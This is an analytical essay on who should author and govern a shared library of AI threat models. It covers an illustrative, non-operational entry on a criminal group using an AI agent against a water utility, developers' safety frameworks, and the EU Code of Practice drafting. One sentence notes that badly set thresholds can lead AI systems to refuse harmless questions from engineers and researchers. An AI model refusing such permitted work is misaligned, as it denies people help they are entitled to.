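# Who Should Write and Maintain a Shared Library of AI Threat Models

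## What a shared library of AI threat models would contain

A threat model describes how a harm could come about. It sets out the actor, the actor's goal, the steps, the step that AI makes easier, and the resulting damage. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely on threat models to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. Each developer now writes its own. A shared library would be a maintained, versioned collection that several developers and outside assessors use. Each entry would contain one threat model, along with its evidence, version and access level.

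Most of what outsiders know about developers' threat models comes from the safety frameworks that the companies publish. In these documents a company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one by December 2025. (METR is a research nonprofit, and it proposed this kind of document in 2023.)

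### Lists, threat models, thresholds and evaluations

A threat model starts from a risk and specifies the attacker, the route to the harm, and what the attacker could manage without AI. The simplest thing people confuse with it is a list of risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that MIT's AI Risk Repository collects more than 1,700 risks. An entry in such a list could be "AI-assisted attack on infrastructure," with no information about who would attack, how, or what they could do without AI.

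Once the steps are written down, a developer can set a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which an AI model would add enough danger to call for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind says it first traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to complete one. The evaluation comes last and tests whether a particular model has reached the threshold.

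So an evaluation depends on a threshold, the threshold on a threat model, and the threat model on somebody having listed the risk. A mistake at any of these earlier steps can make the evaluation wrong. Suppose a tester gives an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools) a hacking exercise and must decide whether it passes by succeeding once in five tries or once in a hundred. Zhang points out that the answer depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has. Without a description of the attacker, the tester has no good way to choose the threshold.

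A passing score also does not by itself measure risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats an AI model's abilities as a source of risk, with the harm also depending on attackers, targets and defences. A threat model becomes a risk model when its author estimates the likelihood and severity of its steps. Jackson and colleagues think this work is useful even before it produces numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

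### A sample entry

One entry might describe a low-skilled criminal group that uses an AI agent to disrupt a regional water utility. The group resembles one of Zhang's two worked profiles, a crew of five with rented infrastructure, some money and little knowledge of its target, but it has less technical skill. In this illustrative entry, the baseline and damage fields are not based on any study of real utilities, and the stages are too broad to help anyone carry out an attack.

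| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | About five people with little hacking skill and no experience of water systems. They have modest funds, rented infrastructure and a commercially available AI agent. |
| Goal | Money, through a threat to keep the utility disrupted until it pays. |
| Broad stages | Choose a utility; enter its network; reach the systems on which the service depends; disrupt them; demand payment. |
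| Stage AI eases | Getting from first entry to the systems that matter, where the group's ignorance would otherwise stop it. |
| Baseline without AI | The group hires a specialist, or settles for locking the utility's office computers. |
| Damage | Several days of interrupted or manually run service across a region, plus repair costs; health effects if the outage lasts. |
| Evidence | Tests of AI agents on simulated networks; reports of past incidents at utilities; structured expert estimates for each stage. (A real entry would cite each item. The sample cites none.) |
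| Uncertainty | High on whether success in simulation carries over to real plants, and on whether staff could keep water flowing by hand. Medium on whether such a group would pick a utility at all. |
| Version | 1.0, October 2026. Review after the release of a markedly more capable AI model, or after a new kind of attack. |
| Access level | Public summary, as above. A restricted version for vetted readers would hold detailed steps and estimates. |

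The baseline field deserves more attention than it usually gets, because uplift (the extra ability the group gains from AI) is the difference between the baseline and what the group can do with the agent. Developers already use different baselines. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares with other publicly available research and tools. Amazon's baseline therefore rises as public tools improve while OpenAI's stays fixed, so the same test result could count as large uplift at one company and small uplift at the other. A baseline without AI is also getting harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect AI to become such an ordinary part of attackers' work that researchers may have to recruit participants and compare those with AI help to those without it.

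Each kind of evidence in the table has its own weakness. A test in a simulated network can show that an ability exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how often anyone would use it. Incident reports often omit which tools the attackers had. Experts who know both water systems and AI agents are rare and expensive to hire.

Combining the estimates is also a problem, because most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the agent is strong, with an 80% chance of success at each of two stages, or weak, with a 20% chance at each. Each stage then has a 50% chance of success overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The right answer is 34%, because an agent that is good at one stage is probably good at the other. Jackson and colleagues expect such correlations to be common. They also warn that modelling them quickly becomes demanding,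 since the number of pairwise correlations rises from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

### What developers publish now

The twelve frameworks mostly agree on the main threats. METR finds that biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research come up most often. But Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

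Developers agree less at the level of a single entry. The table below sets six of the cyber passages that METR quotes beside the water-utility case. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the wording, and no developer has endorsed them.

| Developer | Attacker specified | Ability or harm of concern | Does the sample entry fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft ("High" level) | Low-to-medium skill | Highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Yes |
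| Amazon | Moderate skill, such as undergraduate-level knowledge | Finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their use | Probably not: the group has less skill and may need no new vulnerability |
| Magic | In one of its cases, a talented undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing | A substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure | Right harm, much better-equipped attacker |
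| OpenAI ("High" level) | None | Automated operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of vulnerabilities | Depends on the utility's defences |
| Meta | None by skill | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; critical unknown vulnerabilities; large-scale fraud | Only if the utility counts as such a network |
| Anthropic | None | Sophisticated destructive attacks, under investigation with no threshold yet | No threshold to compare |

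An AI model that gave this group real help might therefore cross Microsoft's threshold but not Amazon's, even if both companies applied their own rules faithfully. Some of this wording has since changed, as Anthropic and Meta both issued new versions in the first four months of 2026, but the policies remained uneven. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the twelve companies' policies as of April 2026 and found none in those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Other companies used labels such as "well-resourced" without saying how many resources that meant.

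*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of how much of their threat modelling developers make public. It scores the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Two researchers gave the first scores and two more checked them for consistency. Each score runs from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary).

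Under one criterion directly relevant to a shared library, a company earns credit if it has a risk model for every risk domain it identifies and publishes those models, with potentially dangerous information removed. For full marks, it must also disclose the method, the experts involved and the list of scenarios.

| Developer | Overall score | Using and publishing risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% |
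| OpenAI | 33% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practices would score 54% overall but only 50% on publishing risk models, so copying peers would not produce a full public set of risk models. Meta scored 50% on that criterion for giving concrete threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it tracks. xAI also scored 50%, for setting out five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues call the only case of a risk model published in a framework. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. The criterion allows redaction, so the danger of publishing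 excuses low marks only in part, at best.

These scores are for documents, and a company may do far better work in private. OpenAI, for example, states that it maintains a threat model for each category of risk it tracks and that an internal safety group approves them. The study also gives credit for including a commitment, whether or not it is any good. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since replaced. None of this does much to weaken the narrower finding that outsiders cannot read most of the threat models on which developers' thresholds depend.

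### What a common library would add

The clearest benefit is that outsiders could compare developers' test results. Two developers who test against version 1.0 of the water-utility entry assume the same attacker and the same baseline. Zhang cites a warning from finance, where six major agencies rate companies on environmental and social conduct. Each agency chose its own attributes to measure, and the correlations between their ratings range from only 0.38 to 0.71.

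Version numbers would help readers track changes to the library. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between editions of a framework, with no change log to explain why, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or lowered its standards. In a versioned library, if somebody made the attacker in the water-utility entry more skilled, and so made the threshold harder to cross, the entry would show the date of the edit and the reason for it.

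A shared library would also save labour. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that risk modelling has too few people and too little money to keep up with AI. Developers could share the parts that recur, such as the usual steps of an intrusion, instead of each building them again. Companies that have published no account of attackers could use the library as a starting point. Zhang observes that major developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and that the developer cannot then withdraw) have mostly published no such account, and gives MiniMax and DeepSeek as examples.

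The case against a single shared library is that it could give everyone the same blind spots. Developers are already poor at looking for threats outside their chosen categories: all twelve scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks. A company with an official library might test only against the listed entries. The workshop participants were also moving toward the view that the field needs several risk models, partly because disagreement between models exposes the assumptions that matter most. That seems right, but it bears more on how to design the library than on whether to build one. The library could hold rival entries for the same threat, with common fields so that readers can see where they differ, and could accept new entries from people outside the companies.

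No organization appears to maintain such a library today. The closest equivalent is MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues the techniques of real attackers in cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nothing similar exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, and that much of the institutional structure needed to check and update risk models has yet to be built. Zhang has proposed a public database of attacker profiles, with an external body to verify them.

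The library would need a custodian to decide what enters it, who may read it, and when an entry is changed or removed. The custodian need not write the entries. Four kinds of organisation could plausibly do the job: an industry consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies fund and govern; a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute; a standards body such as ISO, which issues technical standards by formal consensus; or an independent nonprofit that the assessed firms do not govern. Five tests distinguish them: whether the people affected have good reason to accept the custodian's decisions (legitimacy); whether it can resist capture, a steady shift in its decisions toward the interests of the firms it is meant to check; whether it can obtain and protect classified or hazardous information; whether it can revise entries before they become outdated; and whether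 it has lasting funding.

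## The separate jobs of writing and keeping a library

Writing and keeping a shared library involves eight separate jobs. Somebody has to propose an entry, supply evidence for it, decide whether to include it, set its parameters (the numbers and other assumptions), restrict details that could help an attacker, revise it, retire it, and settle disputes about it. An organisation that does one of these jobs well may be a poor choice for another.

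### Eight jobs

The table shows how the jobs apply to the water-utility entry. The judgements about power and skill are inferences from how such an entry would work, since there is no library to observe.

| Job | In the water-utility entry | Power it gives | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Suggesting that a small criminal group with an AI agent deserves an entry | Puts a threat on the agenda | Imagination about attackers; enough knowledge of AI to see what has changed |
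| Supplying evidence | Providing test results, incident reports and expert estimates | Chooses which facts everyone else sees | Experience with AI testing or water plants; access to data |
| Deciding on inclusion | Accepting or rejecting the entry | Determines which threats developers treat as official | Judgement across several fields; independence from those who gain or lose |
| Setting parameters | Fixing the group's skill, its budget, the baseline and the odds at each stage | Makes a threshold easier or harder to cross | Risk modelling; careful questioning of experts |
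| Restricting detail | Deciding who may read the detailed steps | Controls who is able to criticise the entry | Security knowledge; a sense of what outsiders need |
| Revising | Raising the agent's assumed ability after a new release | Tightens or loosens tests already in use | Constant attention to AI models, attacks and defences |
| Retiring | Withdrawing the entry once utilities have closed off the route | Ends the pressure to test for the threat | Telling a threat that has gone from one that has merely gone quiet |
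| Settling disputes | Hearing a developer's complaint about the baseline | Has the last word on the other decisions | Fair procedure; distance from the original decision |

The parameters set for an entry can determine whether a developer's AI model counts as dangerous. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the criminal group succeeds 30% of the time with the agent's help. If the baseline, the group's chance of success without AI, is set at 10%, the agent triples the group's chance. If the baseline is set at 25%, on the assumption that the group would otherwise hire a specialist, the agent raises the chance by only a fifth. Under a threshold of "doubles the attacker's chance of success," the same AI model, with the same test results, would count as dangerous with the first baseline but not with the second.

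Proposing entries carries much less risk, and a library could open that job to almost anyone. The custodian can reject a bad proposal, but it can't assess a threat that nobody has raised. Proposers would need to agree on what "threat modelling" means, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the term has two meanings. In cybersecurity, it means working out the threats to a system, such as an intruder tampering with it. In AI risk management, it sometimes means working out the threats that an AI system poses to society, which are the ones the library would cover.

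Supplying evidence is also easy to confuse with approving the result. Stelling and colleagues gave one company only 25% for outside validation of its risk models, even though outside experts help to build its threat models. Those experts do not review the final versions. A custodian that listed its expert contributors as a sign of approval would be confusing the two roles.

Developers who test only against the library can miss threats whose entries were rejected or retired. Ziosi and colleagues cite a similar worry that risk taxonomies can look more complete than they are. A custodian could limit the problem by keeping rejected and retired entries on file, with its reasons for each decision.

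Authors propose threat models and supply evidence, and the custodian does most of the rest. Both help set parameters. An author can suggest the group's budget, but the custodian has to accept a figure before developers can all use the same one. It is awkward for a custodian to settle disputes alone, since many of the complaints will be about its own decisions.

### Making developers use the library

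Enforcement is separate from these eight jobs. It means requiring developers to test against an entry, checking that they ran the tests properly, and deciding what happens if the risk is too high.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how five safety-critical industries handle risk modelling. International bodies often write the standards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power and the Basel Committee does for banking. National regulators often make risk modelling compulsory, and the firms carry it out. For AI, the paper lists several choices that governments still have to make, including whether to require risk modelling, whose standards should apply, who does the modelling, who audits it and whether the results become public. It sketches one possible answer, in which developers do the modelling,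 independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with a risk limit they have set in advance.

That limit does not belong in a library entry. An entry can contain an estimate of how often an attack would cut off a region's water and for how long. How much of that risk a society should accept is a political question, which Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave to policymakers.

Shared scenarios can acquire legal force. Bank regulators require periodic stress tests against fixed, severe scenarios such as a deep recession. Nuclear regulators require plants to withstand a set list of accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe. Once a scenario is legally binding, firms have much more reason to fight over its wording. Developers would have less reason to fight over a voluntary library, but they could ignore it. A regulator that adopted the library could adopt a numbered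 version, so that the custodian's later edits would not automatically change the law.

### Who should develop an evaluation?

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for deciding which organisations should do this kind of work, although it covers evaluations rather than threat models. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four approaches.

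| Who develops the evaluation | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Information security; independence; access to classified information | High cost; does little to build up outside evaluators |
| A government institute with contractors | Specialist expertise; easier oversight; access to classified information | High cost; effort of coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Replication; room to experiment; growth of the field | Weaker quality control; less public accountability |
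| AI companies, by choice or under a mandate | Expertise; low cost | Conflict of interest; weaker quality control |

Thurnherr and colleagues see a case for making AI companies bear most of the cost of evaluations, because the companies stand to gain most from advanced AI. But paying for an evaluation is a different job from developing it, and a company that does both has an incentive to prefer tests that favour it. Outside groups can have the same incentive if they depend on repeat business from the companies.

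The memo's abstract refers to nine criteria for choosing between the approaches, but the main text numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it demands, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the evaluation, and whether the developer has good incentives to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the AI model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily others can verify that it works. An appendix also covers how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is. Neither is numbered in the main text, which may explain the discrepancy.

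The sorting has two steps, adapted from the nine audit regimes that Stein and colleagues (2024) compared in *Public vs Private Bodies*. Decision-makers first rule out organisations that lack the expertise, clearance, access or money to develop the evaluation. They then judge which of the remaining organisations is most suitable, based on which would be fastest or most efficient and which is independent enough given how much it matters to prevent the harm. If a capable organisation has interests that conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty evaluation, and how long that would take. A company with a conflict of interest can therefore remain a candidate if others can check its work.

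Who should develop an evaluation can vary widely, even within biology. For an evaluation that tests whether an AI model gives detailed instructions for developing advanced biological weapons, Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes and related public bodies should do the work in-house. The testers need extensive access to the model and possibly classified information, and government specialists can contribute their knowledge without compromising its security.

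The other evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone work towards a biological weapon using unclassified information. An uplift study with human participants is a suitable method. It takes expertise in biology but little money and no secret information, and it requires special access only if the developer plans to release the model openly. The memo recommends funding several outside groups to do this work, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop evaluations that others can verify. It recommends the same for tests of cyber misuse in which testers probe an AI model without seeing its inner workings.

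The potential harm is very large in both biological cases, but the work requires different information and access in each. This is a good argument against assigning all of the library's entries in a field, such as biology, to one author. Even a single entry might need two authors, since an outside group could write the public summary while government specialists write the restricted version.

### Where the method fails for threat models

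Much of this reasoning also applies to writing entries. Authors need relevant expertise, some will need clearance, and if a threat could cause harm soon, its author must work quickly. But the method was designed for a later stage of the work. Thurnherr and colleagues say that someone must generate risk models before anyone can know which evaluations to develop.

This makes some of their criteria circular when the task is to write the threat model. These criteria depend on how bad the harm could be, how soon it could come and how sensitive the information is. An existing threat model can supply those answers for an evaluation, but whoever writes a new entry is supposed to find them. A custodian would have to begin with a rough guess and reassign the work if the guess proved wrong. It would also need a cautious way to receive proposals, because nobody can tell whether a biological proposal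 contains dangerous detail until someone competent has read it.

Access to AI models also matters less, because nobody needs an unreleased model to describe the criminal group, its goal, what it could do without AI, or the damage from a water outage. The companies therefore have a weaker claim to write those parts than to write about the stage that AI makes easier, for which they have early test results and records of how people use their products.

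Verification is a more serious difficulty. Other groups can repeat an evaluation, but they can't check a threat model of an unprecedented catastrophe against past catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues describe some partial checks, such as comparing the estimate for one step with the results of a controlled trial, or varying the inputs to see whether the conclusions hold up. A risk model that passes the second check could still be wrong. The Oxford method lets a company with a conflict of interest do the work if a public body can verify it, but that safeguard is much weaker for threat models. So it makes sense to take evidence from companies but have someone else decide which threat models to include and what parameters to use.

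The memo favours a market with many evaluation developers, supported by measures such as grants, accreditation and help in negotiating access to AI models. A library would also benefit from competition among authors, but competition among custodians would be less useful because developers could choose the library whose baseline suited them, and outsiders would again struggle to compare results.

### What the workshop said about roles

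Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants discussed who should build, update and validate risk models. Some argued that AI companies should be responsible for producing at least the baseline models. External evaluators could then validate, challenge or extend these with independent information. These external checks matter most when a government uses a risk model to set a threshold, because people also need to see the process as independent and open to challenge.

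The participants thought domain expertise was necessary but not enough. Few people understand both water plants and AI agents, so each entry needs a team to write it, which also makes it harder to find reviewers who had no part in the writing.

The paper firmly opposes letting the same organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it. SaferAI has already come close to this, since it helped G42 write a safety framework that it later scored. Engineers keep the roles apart through an established practice called independent verification and validation. According to Touzet and colleagues, the US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and keeps design, control of materials, and construction and testing separate enough for each to be checked independently. Jackson and colleagues suggest research on assigning evaluators at random and on making their relationship with developers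 deliberately adversarial.

Calling a reviewer "external" does not guarantee this separation. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They list possible remedies, including pooled funding, rotating auditors from a list managed by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings. They also note that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous external evaluation. A strict rule against mixing roles could leave a library with very few reviewers.

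Workshop participants also favoured sharing general insights widely, but sharing detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its raw values, which can be more sensitive and transfer less well to other settings. For the water-utility entry, a custodian could publish the order of the stages and how they depend on one another, but withhold the odds. This seems sensible for security, but it would keep outsiders from checking the parameters, so at least one body outside the custodian should be able to read them.

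Liability could stop information from reaching the library. A company that reports a dangerous scenario before anyone has a fix may face legal action or damage to its reputation. The participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect those who report in good faith.

### Oversight and its trade-offs

Some participants liked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example for the top of the system. The IPCC draws on many independently developed models and presents a central assessment, which would suit a library that holds rival entries for the same threat. But Jackson and colleagues report that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that its outputs have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. An equivalent body for AI would also face commercial pressure,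 since frontier developers have strong reasons to present the risks of their systems as low.

The participants also wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to help organisations share information. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential, voluntary channel that NASA has run since 1976. It began because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. NASA is a government agency, so the example supports separating such a channel from the regulator more than it supports separating it from government. The paper also argues for an AI version of the information-sharing centres that firms in other industries use to exchange warnings quickly.

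Such channels would help with revision. The participants proposed recording every assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it. When a novel attack is reported, the maintainers could look up which assumptions it undermines. The participants did not agree on how often to update, but most thought that important new evidence should trigger a revision, not just a fixed schedule. The reviser would need help from others to notice that evidence, because companies hold the usage logs and governments may hold much of the threat intelligence. The paper suggests that governments could have a coordinating role here.

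The choice of institution also affects what the entries can look like. Thresholds fixed in advance require simple, repeatable risk models and clear procedures, while exploratory research can tolerate more complexity. Broad participation can increase legitimacy, but it makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small specialist body may work better day to day but fail to gain the trust or information it needs. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing arrangements to suit each decision rather than looking for one best institution. For a library, that could mean consulting widely on which threats to include and having a small team revise the entries. Nobody has yet tested these views on a working library.

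### Whom researchers expect to do the modelling

Ziosi and colleagues name the people best placed to work on each open problem they identify. Three of the problems concern risk modelling.

| Open problem | People named |
|---|---|
| Making risk models comprehensive and capturing how their parts interact | Developers' safety and risk-modelling teams; AI safety and risk-modelling researchers; experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity |
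| Combining evidence from different sources | Developers' safety and risk-modelling teams; risk-modelling researchers; companies that deploy the AI models; third-party evaluators |
| Presenting estimates clearly without hiding uncertainty | Developers' safety and risk-modelling teams; researchers in risk modelling and measurement; experts in relevant fields |

Every row lists developers, and none lists regulators or standards bodies. Elsewhere, the paper names standards bodies among those who define acceptable risk, and regulators among those who identify sources of risk and set requirements for external assessment. This broadly fits the workshop's view that companies should produce the baseline models and others should check them.

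However, the lists name people who could help solve research problems, which does not mean those people should have authority over the answers. A water engineer may be the best judge of how long a plant can run by hand, but that expertise gives the engineer no special right to decide that the library should include attacks on utilities and leave out some other threat.

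## Legitimacy and the right to decide which threats count

The people who would suffer if the library left out a real threat have no part in choosing its entries. Legitimacy is what gives them good reason to accept the maintainers' choices, even if they would have chosen differently.

Legal authority does not give a body this standing, and neither does expertise. A parliament could give a body the power to decide what goes on the list, and people could still reasonably object if the body decided in private with the companies. But a scientific panel can produce a list that most people accept even without legal power.

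### Three sources of legitimacy

In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' say in a decision, mainly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from how well the decision solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added a third part, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between citizens' demands and the decision. It covers whether the procedure works, whether anyone can hold the decision-makers to account, whether outsiders can see what they do, and whether they listen to a fair range of people.

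The library's legitimacy depends on whether people exposed to the threats had a say in which ones to include, whether the custodian followed a fair and open procedure, and whether the entries lead to tests that catch real dangers.

In Schmidt's account, good results can make up for limited participation, and broad participation can make up for poor results, but good procedure makes up for neither. Publishing the custodian's minutes, for example, will not win acceptance for a useless library. Bad procedure does more damage, because bias or incompetence in the process leads people to doubt everything else. A single private meeting between the custodian and a developer about a threshold could discredit a good library.

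Schmidt also counts consultation with interest groups as part of the procedure, separate from the say citizens have through politics. So a body can show that it is open by hearing from hundreds of organisations without showing that the public agrees with it.

The theory is about the European Union, which at least has an elected parliament. Scharpf thought that even the EU's legitimacy had to rest mainly on its results, because its citizens do not directly elect a government and lack a strong common identity. A library's custodian would have no voters, and its results would be hard to see. If no utility suffers an AI-assisted attack for five years, the library may have worked, or nobody may have tried. The custodian would therefore have to rely heavily on fair procedure, which Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, calls indispensable but no substitute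 for the other two kinds of legitimacy.

### Does a custodian need legitimacy at all?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Entries in the library steer what developers test.
2. Evidence alone does not settle which harms, which attackers and which severity cut-offs belong in it.
3. People whose choices expose others to risk need those others' consent or, failing that, an accountable procedure.

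Even if the library were only advisory, it could still steer people who did not want to follow it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, is voluntary, but the European Commission says that signing it brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't follow it have to prove compliance some other way, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes as possibly slower and more burdensome. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), who support a strict Code, predict in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that American courts will treat a failure to follow the Code as a lack of reasonable care, though no court has to agree.

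The Code is backed by binding law, and a new library would not be. It is therefore fair to reply that the library is "only advisory" while nobody has adopted it. That reply gets weaker with each developer, insurer or regulator that starts to use the entries, and the project's whole purpose is to get them to do so. A custodian that waited for adoption before setting its procedures would already have made the most important choices without them.

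Experts can't decide what belongs in the library on technical grounds alone, because someone must first choose which harms count. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) cites the scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, whose list of a risk-based regulator's tasks includes stating who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. In one of Fry's examples, European meat inspectors look for the bacteria that make consumers ill. A laboratory can find the bacteria, but someone first had to decide that the safety system should measure harm to consumers rather than, say, injuries to slaughterhouse workers.

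The water-utility entry mixes the two kinds of question. Testers can measure how often the AI agent gets through a simulated network, but no measurement can settle whether several days without water in one region is severe enough to include in the library, or whether the library should also cover mass discrimination by AI systems that screen job applicants. Even the baseline is partly a choice, and OpenAI and Amazon picked different ones. Still, the argument from expertise holds for most fields in an entry. A custodian could leave those fields to specialists and clearly mark the few value judgements so that outsiders know where to object.

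The custodian cannot ask everyone who drinks from a public water supply for consent, and it could never decide anything if each of them had a veto, so it needs an accountable procedure instead. Attackers cause the harm and developers release the AI models, but the custodian shares the blame if it sets a threshold badly. If the threshold is too high, a developer can release a dangerous model and truthfully say that it passed, while a threshold that is too low may lead developers to refuse harmless questions from water engineers and security researchers. Either mistake can harm people who had no say in the threshold. It seems reasonable to ask for more accountability as more developers come to rely on the library.

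### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The Code's drafting is a useful precedent because its drafters had to decide which risks every developer of the most capable models should assess. The law left them a lot of room. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that EU legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late and that the resulting provisions were relatively vague.

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, ran the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They wrote the first draft themselves with the AI Office's support, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes most of these steps.

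| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | The AI Office invites participants and holds a public consultation, which draws about 430 responses |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend an online opening session |
| 23 October 2024 | The chairs hold the first workshop for AI developers only |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, followed by 354 written comments |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, followed by a survey and more meetings |
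| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with written comments due by 30 March |
| July 2025 | Final version, about three months late |

Thirteen people drafted the Code, and nearly a thousand participants could comment on it. That is a sensible division for a technical text, and the repeated drafts let participants see whether their comments had changed anything. Elected politicians had passed the Act, and representatives of the member states followed the drafting through the AI Board. Formally, the Code had some support from all three sources.

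The complaints were mostly about access. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that the roughly 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and did not receive the promised minutes. In the large meetings, they submitted questions beforehand and voted on one another's through an online tool. They couldn't unmute themselves, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

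Companies also complained, with Google telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That was true by headcount, but a small group that meets the drafters in private can have more influence than a large one that votes on questions. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports the Commission's defence that nobody received "structural favouring" and that everyone could engage through the same channels. But the Commission itself says that it invited developers to dedicated workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about equal channels. The Code's focus on developers was a good reason to consult them closely, but the Commission had just as much reason to publish the minutes.

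Some of the investigation's other claims rest on anonymous insiders, and its authors campaign against corporate lobbying. They also looked into the consultants who supported the AI Office. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants. A library's custodian would face the same problem with whoever sorts its proposals, even if that person has no vote.

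#### The fight over the list of risks

The second draft of the Code separated "systemic risks," which developers would have to assess, from additional risks that they would only have to consider. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged among the optional risks. The third draft put it there, so developers would have to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

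Members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to protest that the drafts reinterpreted and narrowed a law legislators had already agreed. They called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move" (ANSA, 2025). In Scharpf's terms, they were defending input legitimacy against a group of unelected experts.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies got what they wanted. The timing is consistent with this, but the chairs could have reached the same view independently. That view is defensible, because discrimination usually builds up across many ordinary uses of an AI system, and a test for one dangerous ability may not reveal it. A library could avoid some of this suspicion if its change log also named who requested each edit.

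The final Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. The compromise leaves much of the work of identifying these to the companies.

Developers also had power because they could refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before there was a final text. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had come to treat big companies' signatures as the measure of the Code's success, which made the threat of refusal effective. They also say that the Commission gave a few leading American firms exclusive access to the latest text near the end. The Commission could have given the Code general validity without the firms' signatures. The custodian of a voluntary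 library would have no such fallback, so it would be more vulnerable to a walkout. It would help to decide in advance that the custodian can publish an entry over a developer's objection, with the objection printed beside it.

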